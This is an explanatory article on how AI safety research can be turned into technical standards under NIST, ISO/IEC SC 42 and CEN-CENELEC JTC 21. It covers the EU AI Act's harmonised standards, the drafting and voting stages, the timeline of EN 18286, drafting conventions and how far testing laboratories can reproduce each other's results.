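# Designing AI safety research for technical standards at NIST, ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC

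## What is a technical standard, and why would AI safety researchers want to shape one?

A technical standard is a published document that sets out how to make, test, describe or manage something, so that different organisations can do it in the same way and an outsider can check whether they have. In a simple food standard, experts set how much lead a type of food may contain, in parts per million. A laboratory measures a representative sample, and the food passes or fails. The laboratory staff don't need to know why the experts chose that limit.

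Standards for artificial intelligence start from much vaguer requirements. Under the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, companies must give certain systems an "appropriate level" of robustness, meaning roughly that a system keeps working properly when its inputs or surroundings change. To check this for a program that ranks job applicants, a tester would need to know which changes to try and how many failures are too many. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2025), whose guide to standard-setting under the Act is the source of the lead example, think experts are unlikely to come up with similar numbers for AI, because the field is so diverse and lacks decades of product experience. A standard can still make such requirements more specific. The Act also requires that the risk left over after safety measures be "acceptable", and Pouget and colleagues say a standard could specify to whom the risk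 must be acceptable, who should judge it, how to estimate it, and which hazards a competent developer should already know about.

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) compares the Act's requirement that data have "appropriate statistical properties" with the EU's specification for medical tests that detect HIV or SARS-CoV-2. The medical specification sets the number of experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which metrics to record and which thresholds the test must exceed. European standards bodies call this kind of requirement "objectively verifiable". Writing equally precise requirements for AI is largely a research problem, because someone has to find out which statistical properties of a dataset matter before a committee can sensibly require anyone to measure them.

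People in AI use the word "standard" loosely. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) complains that almost everyone agrees standards for the most capable models are important, but that it is often unclear what kind of standard they mean. Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), an early and influential case for engaging with standards, gives even popular software libraries such as PyTorch a standardising role, because so many people build on them. In the narrower sense, which matters most for law and certification, a standard is a technical document published by a standards body, an organisation whose members have agreed on the text. They agree by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, not unanimity. Cihon notes that small changes to a text are often enough to reach it.

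Conformity assessment is the process of checking whether a system or company meets a standard. A company may do the assessment itself and declare the result, or an outside body may do it and issue a certificate.

### NIST, SC 42 and JTC 21

Three institutions with different roles matter most for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement institute. It does research, writes voluntary guidance and contributes to the standards bodies, but it does not issue consensus standards on AI itself. Its AI Risk Management Framework gives organisations a structure for managing AI risks, though Pouget and Zuhdi find that it gives them little help in deciding which risks are acceptable. Formal US standards come from what Brookings' *Small yards, big tents* describes as an industry-led system of mostly sectoral organisations under the umbrella of the American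 National Standards Institute, an independent nonprofit.

SC 42 (in full, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) is the international committee for AI standards. It is part of the joint information technology committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 1987. The joint committee's earlier work includes the JPEG image format. Countries vote in SC 42 through their national standards bodies, some of which are government agencies and some independent. Each country has a mirror committee where companies, universities and other interested parties comment on drafts and decide how the country will vote. A researcher who wants to help draft standards normally goes through this committee too, because the national bodies appoint the experts.

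CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, created JTC 21 in June 2021. Like SC 42, it draws its experts from national bodies, but it also has the legal task of writing the standards that support the AI Act. Officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, attend its meetings and check whether the drafts match the law, but they don't draft anything themselves.

According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, SC 42 had published 44 standards by July 2026 and had 48 in development, while JTC 21 had published 18 and had 35 in development. These totals include technical reports, which inform but set no requirements, and some documents on subjects far from safety testing, such as SC 42's report on environmental sustainability and JTC 21's standard on the competence of AI ethicists. Closer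 to safety, SC 42 has published a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, a standard for AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001) and another for the bodies that audit those systems (ISO/IEC 42006). JTC 21 had published its quality management standard for the AI Act by July, but its texts on risk management, human oversight, bias and cybersecurity were still drafts. CEN and CENELEC had announced exceptional measures to publish the key texts by the end of 2026 in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

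The two committees share material where they can. Europeans prefer to reuse international standards, partly because world trade rules discourage countries from using their own standards as trade barriers. But international standards sometimes don't fit European requirements. The European Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard. Researchers who get a method into an SC 42 document therefore still have more to do to get it into European law.

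### How a voluntary document gains force

A published standard is voluntary on its own, and gains force through how governments, customers and courts use it.

EU law gives harmonised standards an unusually direct legal effect. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards organisations write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. If the Commission finds that the finished text satisfies the request and the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, which means that market surveillance authorities and courts presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since the authorities must now show that a company falls short. Companies can ignore the standard and work out for themselves what "appropriate"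 means, but then they bear the risk of misreading the law. This gives cautious companies a strong reason to use the standard, so the wording of each clause matters a good deal.

The Commission's current request covers only part of the AI Act. It concerns high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for sensitive uses such as education, medical devices or the assessment of job applications, and it names ten areas:

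- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- logging
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after release
- conformity assessment

This request does not directly cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A company that builds a hiring tool on a language model has to deal with these standards because of the tool, while the model's developer has separate duties, which a voluntary code of practice spells out. Article 40 of the AI Act, on harmonised standards, allows for requests for standards on general-purpose models, but according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, the Commission chose to try out the code first. This is a limitation for safety researchers because much of their work concerns how the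 most capable models behave in general, and the standards with the strongest legal effect apply to particular uses.

Outside the EU's system, standards gain force by slower routes, which Cihon describes. Governments refer to them in regulations and purchasing rules. In the US Department of Defense, a project manager can cite a software standard in the request for proposals, write it into the contract and judge the contractor's work against it. Multinational companies make similar demands of their suppliers. A company that follows a recognised standard may also be better placed in a lawsuit or pay less for insurance.

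Trade law also gives international standards some force, because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must base their technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist. Cihon treats this force as limited. Governments have notified some 25,000 national measures under the relevant WTO agreement but brought only six disputes, and the agreement covers products and the processes tied to them, not basic research.

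### From a research result to changed practice

Cihon argues that safety researchers can have more influence by helping to write standards than by advising politicians. Politicians may ignore the advice of an expert who testifies to a legislature or sits on a United Nations expert group, whereas an expert on a standards committee helps write the text itself, which may take effect in many countries, and can keep doing research meanwhile. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) includes standards development among the AI governance jobs that need technically trained people. Mueller (2026) goes further and defends voluntary consensus standards as the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI, given that ideal governance is out of reach.

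The expected benefit comes only if a series of steps all succeed, and any of them can fail. Suppose a research team finds a way of altering medical scans that exposes errors ordinary test sets miss. A committee turns the method into a clause that requires developers of diagnostic systems to run the test and record the result. Developers adopt the standard because it gives them a presumption of conformity or because hospitals insist on it. An auditor examines the records and perhaps repeats the test. Some developers get bad results and retrain their models before selling them, and patients benefit.

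An attempt to turn research into a standard can fail before the committee meets. The test may work only on the team's own model, or other specialists may doubt that it measures anything important. Cihon says consensus procedures are useful partly because they separate mature research from immature research. A striking paper can easily fail to pass them.

A sound result can also fail to become a clause in a standard, because somebody has to propose it in the right form at the right moment. In 2019, few people from the leading laboratories were on the committees to do this. Cihon found only Google and Microsoft on the American mirror committee for SC 42, and none of the leading AI organisations on the British one. That has since changed to some degree. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*, a record of a panel on AI standards, names a standards lead from OpenAI and a Google DeepMind employee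 who works on standards as speakers. Attendance does not guarantee success either. Pouget and colleagues explain that a working group may settle a dispute by leaving out the controversial material, even if the standard then no longer covers everything the Commission requested.

Whether anyone adopts the clause depends on incentives, and Cihon distinguishes two kinds of standard. Companies have their own reasons to adopt the first kind. For example, a company that builds to the Wi-Fi standard gains customers because its devices work with everyone else's. The second kind, as with pollution, asks a company to bear a cost for the benefit of outsiders. Each company does better by leaving that cost to its competitors, so these standards need pressure from regulators, customers or the public. Most safety requirements are of the second kind. The incentive is weakest for standards on how laboratories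 conduct research, since buyers don't see the research or base their purchases on it. Cihon concluded that market forces alone would not bring such standards into use, and knew of no precedent for standards that govern fundamental research.

An audit can be only as good as the clause it applies. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre assessed eight promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of every one as middling or poor. It expected compliance with nearly all of them to be difficult to assess. The transparency standard of the IEEE, an engineers' professional association, defines five measurable tiers, so an auditor can determine which tier a system has reached. But the tiers are not linked to risk, so the auditor has little basis for objecting that a dangerous system should have reached a higher one.

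A certificate also doesn't prove that anything has become safer. The best evidence in Cihon's report comes from ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. By 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications across 171 countries, even though certifying a single facility could cost more than $100,000. So companies will spend real money on a voluntary standard. ISO 14001 spread better practices to middling firms that had never used their environmental record as a selling point. But it didn't solve the larger environmental problems, and Cihon concludes that standards won't be a complete solution for AI either.

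This record also suggests that standards would have the most effect on AI companies behind the leading firms, because standards usually spread practices that the leaders have already worked out. That raises the minimum level of safety practice, which is useful when thousands of companies are putting AI into products and many have no safety specialists. Standards do less about risks that first appear in the most advanced models, where nobody has an established practice to pass on. A badly chosen requirement could even burden careful developers while reckless ones ignore it. Another worry is that standards make AI cheaper to build and sell across borders, and so draw more money into a race. Cihon accepts that standards have this effect and points out that the committees will produce it whether or not safety researchers take part.

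## How does a draft become a standard, and how long does it take?

ISO estimates that an international standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. The first European standard for the AI Act took more than five years from its committee's first meeting to the day it gained legal effect. At both the international and European levels, experts write a draft, then countries comment and vote on it. For harmonised standards, the European Commission also formally requests the standard at the start and assesses it at the end. Researchers can change almost any part of a standard while experts are drafting it, but by the final vote it is nearly fixed.

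### The international stages

To start a new SC 42 project, a sponsor, usually a national standards body, submits a proposal that defines the project's scope. The committee's participating countries then have about twelve weeks to vote. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook, two-thirds of those voting must be in favour. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five countries must also commit experts to the work, which prevents projects from going ahead with broad support but no one to write the standard. For researchers, the wording of the scope matters most at this point, because it is hard to fit a test for language models into a project that countries approved for image classifiers.

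A working group of experts then writes the working draft. Countries don't vote on it. The group's convenor decides when the experts agree well enough to move on. This stage can take a few months or well over a year. A researcher in the group can propose whole clauses, argue over definitions or introduce a new test.

The text then becomes a committee draft, and the participating countries have eight to sixteen weeks to comment. The committee's leaders judge whether there is consensus, and if in doubt they can treat a two-thirds majority as enough. Large changes are still possible. However, a researcher outside the working group now has to persuade a national mirror committee to submit a comment with replacement wording and a reason, and experts from other countries have to accept it.

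The draft international standard goes to the wider group of ISO and IEC national members for a twelve-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do "no" votes without technical reasons. Comments can still lead to technical changes, though a working group that has just won a vote has good reason to keep them small. If the group makes technical changes, the countries have eight weeks to vote on a final draft, which needs the same majorities to pass. Otherwise the text can go straight to publication. Once the text goes to publication, only editorial corrections are possible.

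These voting and comment periods add up to about 40 weeks if the committee draft is open for comment for the minimum eight weeks. Most of the three years therefore goes into writing the text and resolving comments, so shorter ballots would save less time than one might expect.

### The European stages

The European process for harmonised standards starts with a request from the Commission. The Commission refines a draft of the request with the standards organisations and other interested parties, and representatives of the EU governments must approve it. The standards organisations can refuse the request, but Pouget and colleagues say they usually accept, even if they doubt they can finish on time. The AI request took a year to go from first published draft (May 2022) to adoption (May 2023). Researchers can try to influence which subjects a request covers, but the methods are decided later.

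JTC 21's working groups then write the text. Their experts, whom CEN and CENELEC don't pay, must agree unanimously, or failing that reach consensus, to send a draft to the next stage. Drafting is the longest stage and the best time to propose a method. It is also the hardest stage to follow from outside, because the experts aren't allowed to reveal working drafts or ongoing discussions.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In a February 2026 reply, the European Commission argued that standards become part of EU law only when the Commission cites them, and that a court ruling giving the public access to cited standards therefore does not extend to drafts. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), cleared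 the Commission of maladministration but encouraged it to push the standards bodies towards more transparent procedures. For now, researchers outside the committee normally first see the full text at enquiry.

Enquiry lasts twelve weeks. The national bodies comment and vote on the complete draft, and anyone else can comment too. Countries sometimes ask for opposite changes. The working group then has to find a compromise or reject one side's comment, and it may lose that country's vote later if it does. If the feedback is very negative, the group may have to rewrite large parts and hold a second enquiry. A researcher can still get a faulty test replaced at this stage, but a completely new subject would probably have to wait for another edition.

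In the formal vote, the national bodies have eight weeks to accept or reject the revised text. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, it passes if it gets at least 55% of the votes cast and the countries in favour hold at least 65% of the population of all those voting. For standards that the Commission has requested, a 2022 change in EU law lets only bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area decide, so the British and Turkish members of CEN can't change the result. A country can attach comments to a "yes" vote, but only to propose minor edits. A researcher who finds a serious flaw this late can do little except persuade countries to vote "no", which can send the text back for another round of drafting.

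After a successful vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and their members must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. The Commission then assesses the text. It has hired consultants to do this for some other laws, but for AI it relies on its own AI Office and Joint Research Centre. Its checklist includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests.

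The Commission tested this checklist on all the AI drafts in February 2025. About a dozen officials took part, and the main problems they found were in how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. Early reviews like this matter because the final assessment comes after the vote, when changes to a standard are slow. Researchers have no formal role in that assessment. Governments and the European Parliament can still object after a standard is cited, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

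### EN 18286, from first meeting to citation

EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for companies that provide AI, was the first standard for the AI Act to complete all of these steps.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting of JTC 21 | June 2021 | |
| Commission adopts its request | 22 May 2023 | about 23 months |
| Enquiry opens | end of October 2025 | about 29 months |
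| Approval | 11 June 2026 | about 7½ months |
| Publication | July 2026 | about 1 month |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | about 3 months |

The approval date comes from the standard's catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, adds that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. National editions came out sooner, and the British one was available by 23 July, according to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). However, the presumption of conformity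 did not apply until the citation.

The process took about five years and four months, or three years and five months from the adoption of the request. The request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. Nothing happened automatically when JTC 21 missed it, because the request stays in effect. An amended request in June 2025 moved the deadline to 31 August, which JTC 21 also missed. EN 18286, the fastest of the group, came out more than 14 months after the original deadline.

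The committee's forecasts also slipped, by about a year between August 2024 and October 2025. In August 2024 its chair expected the requested standards by the end of 2025. By November the aim was late 2025 or early 2026, and in April 2025 CEN-CENELEC warned that some would run further into 2026. According to press reports a month later, based on an internal timeline, most were expected shortly after August 2026, and they would cover only part of the law's requirements. In October 2025 the target became the last quarter of 2026.

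The difficulty of standardising AI can't fully explain the delays. Pouget and colleagues point out that the European organisations also struggled to deliver standards on time for the EU's laws on medical devices and radio equipment, even when they started early.

### The emergency measures of autumn 2025

On 30 September 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee their committees, paused new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, although they acknowledged that some of these met a market need. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes the pause as a way to help JTC 21 concentrate on the harmonised standards.

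A more controversial package of measures followed in mid-October. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, the standard could be published without a formal vote.

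Committee members objected to the package. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the boards had consulted the European organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. It said the small group would only help consolidate the drafts, and every national member and stakeholder could still take part in the enquiry.

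This fairly answers the complaint that the measures shut people out of the enquiry, but it is less convincing about what their comments can achieve. Normally, the working group goes through the comments and may change the text before the formal vote. Under the package, if the formal vote is skipped, the comments are held over for the next version of the standard. If a university team showed during the enquiry that a robustness test misses a common kind of failure, the committee could accept the point, publish the test anyway and correct it in a later edition. The Commission could refuse to cite a text that falls short of the law, but it would have to notice the problem, and refusing would cause more delay.

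Skipping the formal vote saves its eight weeks and the time needed to prepare a revised text, which is modest compared with the 29 months EN 18286 spent between request and enquiry. The small drafting group probably mattered more for speed, since drafting took most of the time. EN 18286 seems to have gone through the ordinary procedure, because CEN's entry records the close of a formal approval vote.

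### How late standards delayed the law

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By spring 2025 it was clear that companies would not have the standards in time to prepare. MLex reported in May that the Commission was considering a postponement, Poland proposed a pause in June, and the Commission then said publicly that it did not rule one out. It proposed the postponement that November in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

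*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted the postponement. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before duties for high-risk systems in areas such as education and employment were due to apply. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved by a year to 2 August 2028.

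The late standards were an important cause of the delay, but the regulation's preamble also cites the late arrival of other guidance and of the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the law. The timetable of voluntary, technical committee work therefore helped determine when people would get the protection that the Act promises them.

The postponement gave JTC 21 no reason to slow down. When the Commission published its proposal, ETUC expected it to have little effect on the committee's work. The new dates are fixed, so companies can't count on another extension if the standards are late again. According to the preamble, the Commission should also request further standards, without undue delay, for companies that must follow both the AI Act and a product safety law. These are supposed to build on the AI Act standards the Commission has already cited, but so far it has cited only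 one.

### The other drafts in late 2026

| Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published in July 2026 and cited on 14 October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Second enquiry from September to November 2026, according to the German listing |
| Human oversight, bias, cybersecurity | Still drafts in July 2026, with no citation by mid-October |
| Datasets, logging, transparency, accuracy, robustness, conformity assessment | No citation by mid-October 2026 |

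The German listing of a second enquiry on prEN 18228 most likely means that the text changed too much after the first one to go straight to publication. Second enquiries are usually held for that reason, and they let countries comment on the new material. The late 2026 target will be very hard to meet, because an enquiry that ends in November leaves only a few weeks to deal with the comments and publish. Work on accuracy and robustness is lagging because there are too few settled ways to measure them.

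EN 18286 took just under a year from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, prEN 18228, the risk management standard, would be cited in late summer 2027, about three months before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027. Pouget and colleagues suggest that companies ideally need a standard about a year ahead. EN 18286 was cited more than 13 months before the duties apply, but prEN 18228 probably won't be cited early enough. Skipping the formal vote might bring its citation forward by a couple of months.

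The gap also affects companies that want to use EN 18286 now. The standard mainly supports one article of the Act and belongs to a set of standards that depend on each other, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced that it "changes everything". The October 2025 enquiry draft referred readers to an annex of prEN 18228 for more on fundamental rights while prEN 18228 was still a working draft. A company can set up its quality management system today without knowing how the finished risk management standard will require it to judge risks.

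If the standards do not arrive or are inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", which are requirements that it issues itself and that also give a presumption of conformity. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to develop any at that stage. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment.

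The Commission is understandably hesitant to write common specifications itself. It values the agreement between industry and other groups that standards committees can produce, and its officials would face the same unsettled technical questions as JTC 21. Guidance is quicker to issue, but following it doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. Common specifications would move the important conversations for researchers from the national mirror committees to the Commission and its scientific staff.

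### Model releases and revisions

JTC 21 first met 17 months before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months before the Commission adopted its request, and GPT-5 before the enquiry on EN 18286 opened. An evaluation that a working group designed around GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 would have been one model generation out of date by the time the countries could comment on it, and older still when it gained legal effect.

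How much this matters depends on the clause. EN 18286 covers how a company assigns responsibilities, keeps documents and monitors its products after release, and new models don't quickly make such requirements obsolete. A clause that requires a particular set of attack prompts or a minimum score on a named benchmark may be out of date before it is published. The AI Act partly allows for this, because it requires companies to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and its drafters expected the standards to change as the state of the art does.

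The normal review cycle is too slow for urgent corrections. ISO and CEN review their standards at least every five years, when countries decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw them. A committee can start a revision earlier, or write an amendment that changes only some clauses. An amendment is quicker to draft, but countries still have to comment and vote on it. In Europe, the changed text also needs a new assessment and citation before it gives a presumption of conformity. The steps after drafting took almost a year for EN 18286, so an urgent correction to a cited test could take about as long, even if the experts agreed on the new wording immediately.

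The emergency package might shorten the wait for some second editions. CEN-CENELEC has promised that if a standard skips its formal vote, JTC 21 will start work on the next version immediately after publication and address the enquiry comments there. If a researcher's comment comes too late for the first edition, the committee would then consider it for the second without waiting for the five-year review.

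## What must a research result look like before a committee can use it?

Before a committee can use a research result, someone has to turn the report of an experiment into instructions that auditors in different countries will read the same way. This means deciding how binding the text should be and rewriting the result under strict drafting rules. The harder job is to show that the measurement works for people outside the team that invented it.

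### Document types

The latest edition of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), which came into force on 5 October, defines several types of document that differ in how far they commit the committee.

| Type | What it may contain | Votes needed from participating countries | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Information only | Simple majority | No fixed limit |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Requirements that the market needs urgently | Simple majority | Six years at most |
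| Technical specification | Requirements on a subject still under development | Two-thirds | No fixed limit |
| International standard | Requirements | Two-thirds, and no more than a quarter of all members' votes against | No fixed limit |

A technical report may not contain requirements or even recommendations, so it suits a survey of methods or an explanation of why another document requires something. A technical specification can contain requirements, and committees may publish competing specifications as long as none conflicts with an existing international standard. This helps when two research groups have rival tests and nobody can yet tell which is better. A publicly available specification (PAS) can begin as a document published by an outside organisation, which the committee then adopts. The committee must convert a PAS into another type of document within six years or let it lapse.

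These types run roughly from least to most mature, though a committee can skip stages. Part 1 of SC 42's series on the robustness of neural networks is a technical report that surveys methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, was about to go to a vote as a draft standard in November 2025, according to ETUC. At that time SC 42 was preparing its document on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as a technical specification. If a draft standard fails its vote, the committee can publish it as a technical specification instead.

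Lower-level documents such as technical reports carry little legal weight under the AI Act. The Commission's Joint Research Centre explains in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. BSI's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one such document, a technical report proposed in JTC 21 on how the harmonised standards fit together. The report may help companies prepare, but they will not be able to claim conformity with it.

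A new time limit also affects the choice. ISO (2026) now gives every project 36 months to reach approval and automatically cancels those that miss the deadline, although a full standard can get one extension of up to a year. If a test still needs two years of experiments, a committee that puts it straight into a draft standard may lose the whole project. Premature approval is also risky, because from May 2027 each document will have a "stability date" until which users can expect it to stay the same. That date is at most five years away for a first edition, but each later confirmation can add up to 12 years.

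### Drafting rules

In everyday English, "shall", "should", "may" and "can" overlap. In a standard, each has one job, as Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain:

- "Shall" marks a requirement.
- "Should" marks a recommendation.
- "May" gives permission.
- "Can" states a possibility.

If a draft reads "the provider should test the system on data from a second hospital", a company can skip the test and still claim conformity, which it couldn't do if the draft used "shall". A dispute over one verb may therefore be about whether thousands of companies have to pay for a test. ANSI distributes a short ISO guide that tells drafters to settle what they mean before choosing the verb.

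Drafters also label each clause and annex as normative or informative, and an auditor cannot fault anyone for not following informative text. Most of a typical research paper (the motivation, the proposed mechanism, the discussion of odd results) can only go into informative text, so the paper may contribute just two sentences of normative text.

Definitions cause trouble because researchers and lawmakers use the same words differently. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines "accuracy" as a system's capability to perform the task its developers designed it for. The Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible measure of it. A standard may define a term differently from the AI Act only if it does not contradict the Act and flags the difference, and the Act's definition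 still prevails.

A normative reference makes another document part of the requirement. The Commission wants these references to be clear and specific, and wants committees to avoid chains in which one standard refers to a second that refers to a third. A clause that referred testers to an online benchmark would therefore have to name a fixed version, which is awkward if the benchmark's developers keep replacing questions that have leaked into training data.

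ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide to writing standards, separates requirements for a product from methods for testing it and from rules for issuing certificates. Papers often combine the first two, as in "a model is safe if it scores below 5% on our test". A committee that keeps them separate can later replace the test without reopening debate over what the product must achieve. The guide also recommends neutrality about who does the assessment. This matters for tests that require full access to a model's internals, which an outside assessor may not have.

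### Annex ZA

Every candidate harmonised standard needs an Annex ZA, which links its clauses to the articles of the law. The annex must also list any relevant legal requirements that the standard covers only partly or not at all. A clause that only refers to another standard cannot count as covering the law. Bisconti and Galisai want the links to be traceable clause by clause, because a vague mapping weakens the presumption of conformity and makes lawsuits more likely.

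A research finding needs to relate to a specific article of the AI Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer et al., 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. It classes 40 as duties to run a process and 20 as duties to document something. Only 27 directly address a risk source specific to AI, such as biased training data or people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Those 27 come from the articles on data, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The exact split is debatable because all four raters worked in AI at the same institution, and they agreed least on which requirements belonged among the 27.

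The Act doesn't mention some familiar research topics by name. Schnitzer and colleagues found no explicit requirement about distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. Drafters can still put a clause on distribution shift under the Act's general requirement for robustness, but they have to make that connection themselves.

### Evidence and the state of the art

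AI standards have no formal ranking of evidence like the one in medicine, which usually puts systematic reviews of randomised trials near the top and expert opinion near the bottom. ISO/IEC let committees draw on existing national standards, journal articles, original research and descriptions of commercial products, without ranking them. The Commission sets no ranking in its request either. In practice, the evidence has to be good enough that other experts on the committee don't sustain an objection to it.

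The Commission says a harmonised standard must include, where applicable, testing procedures, objectively verifiable criteria and workable methods for assessing compliance. JRC adds that a large number of abstract requirements would do more harm than good. It accepts that standards may be unable to set accuracy metrics and thresholds, or ways of measuring robustness, for every high-risk system, so it wants clear criteria for how a company chooses them and evidence that the choice suits the risk.

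A harmonised standard must also reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Commission defines this as a stage of technical capability that rests on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and that practitioners accept as good practice. It adds that this does not necessarily include research that is still experimental, whereas AI researchers tend to use "state of the art" for the best recent result. A new jailbreak test with impressive results would probably fail this condition until other groups had used it for a while.

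The Act also holds companies to the state of the art, which *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* describes as the measure of how far a company must reduce the risk that remains after safety measures. So a method that becomes accepted practice can raise expectations of companies before any committee has put it in a standard.

The two uses conflict somewhat. JRC wants committees to take full account of modern systems, including those built on generative AI, which many existing international standards don't address. But a committee that waits for consolidated findings will have few settled methods for testing these systems. In its definition, the Commission says only that the state of the art does not "necessarily" include the newest research, so committees have a little room to use it.

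Patents can also keep a sound method out of a standard. Under the ISO/IEC rules, whoever proposes a text must disclose any patents they know of that cover it. The committee then normally needs the patent holder to state that it is willing to license them worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A university that has patented its test should decide whether it will license the patent on those terms before a committee relies on the test.

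### Four tests of readiness

No rulebook sets out a single test for whether research is ready. The demands above, together with ordinary measurement science, suggest four.

A research result should define its terms clearly enough that two readers agree on what a clause using them is about. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) show that "robustness" is far from this clear. They separate "robustness of what", the performance that must stay stable, from "robustness to what", the disturbance it must withstand. A committee also needs to know where people will use the system and how much deterioration in performance is tolerable.

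A competent outsider should be able to repeat the test from the written text alone. For a language model, the text has to specify the model version, the sampling settings, any instructions given before the test questions, and how to decide whether an answer counts as a failure. Published code helps, but it often includes choices that the paper never mentions.

Laboratories that had no part in developing a procedure should get similar results when they follow it. This is separate from repeatability, because one laboratory can get the same result every time and still disagree with another.

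A change in the score should correspond to a change in harm to people. Even choosing a metric requires a judgment about which errors are worse. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it blocks many acceptable videos, while a shop may accept false alarms in order to catch most thieves. The link between score and harm can also depend on people outside the system. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a program that predicts equipment failures, where the danger depends largely on how operators respond to its warnings.

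These tests have no official link to the document types, but a rough correspondence makes sense. A result with clear terms and a useful literature can go into a technical report. A repeatable procedure is enough for a technical specification, which other laboratories can then try out. A committee should want evidence that different laboratories get similar results before it requires a test in a full standard, and evidence linking those results to harm before it sets a pass mark.

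### How far laboratories can disagree

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, provides the usual mathematics for the third test. It splits the variance of a result into two parts. The within-laboratory variance, σ<sub>r</sub>², describes how much results vary when one laboratory repeats the test under the same conditions. The between-laboratory variance, σ<sub>L</sub>², describes how much laboratories differ systematically from one another. Together they give the reproducibility variance:

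σ<sub>R</sub>² = σ<sub>L</sub>² + σ<sub>r</sub>²

In an invented example, laboratories test how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions. Each laboratory writes 500 prompts according to the standard, runs them and reports the percentage of dangerous answers. Repeated tests in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, about what chance alone would produce with 500 independent prompts and a true rate of 5%. But laboratories write prompts of different difficulty and judge borderline answers differently, so the between-laboratory standard deviation is 3 points. The reproducibility standard deviation is then √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16 points.

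Each laboratory's result has a variance of σ<sub>R</sub>², so the difference between two laboratories' results has a variance of 2σ<sub>R</sub>². If the errors are roughly normal, 95% of differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ<sub>R</sub>, which ISO 5725 rounds to 2.8σ<sub>R</sub>. Here that is 2.8 × 3.16, or about 9 percentage points. One laboratory could therefore report 3% and another 11% for the same chatbot without either having made a mistake.

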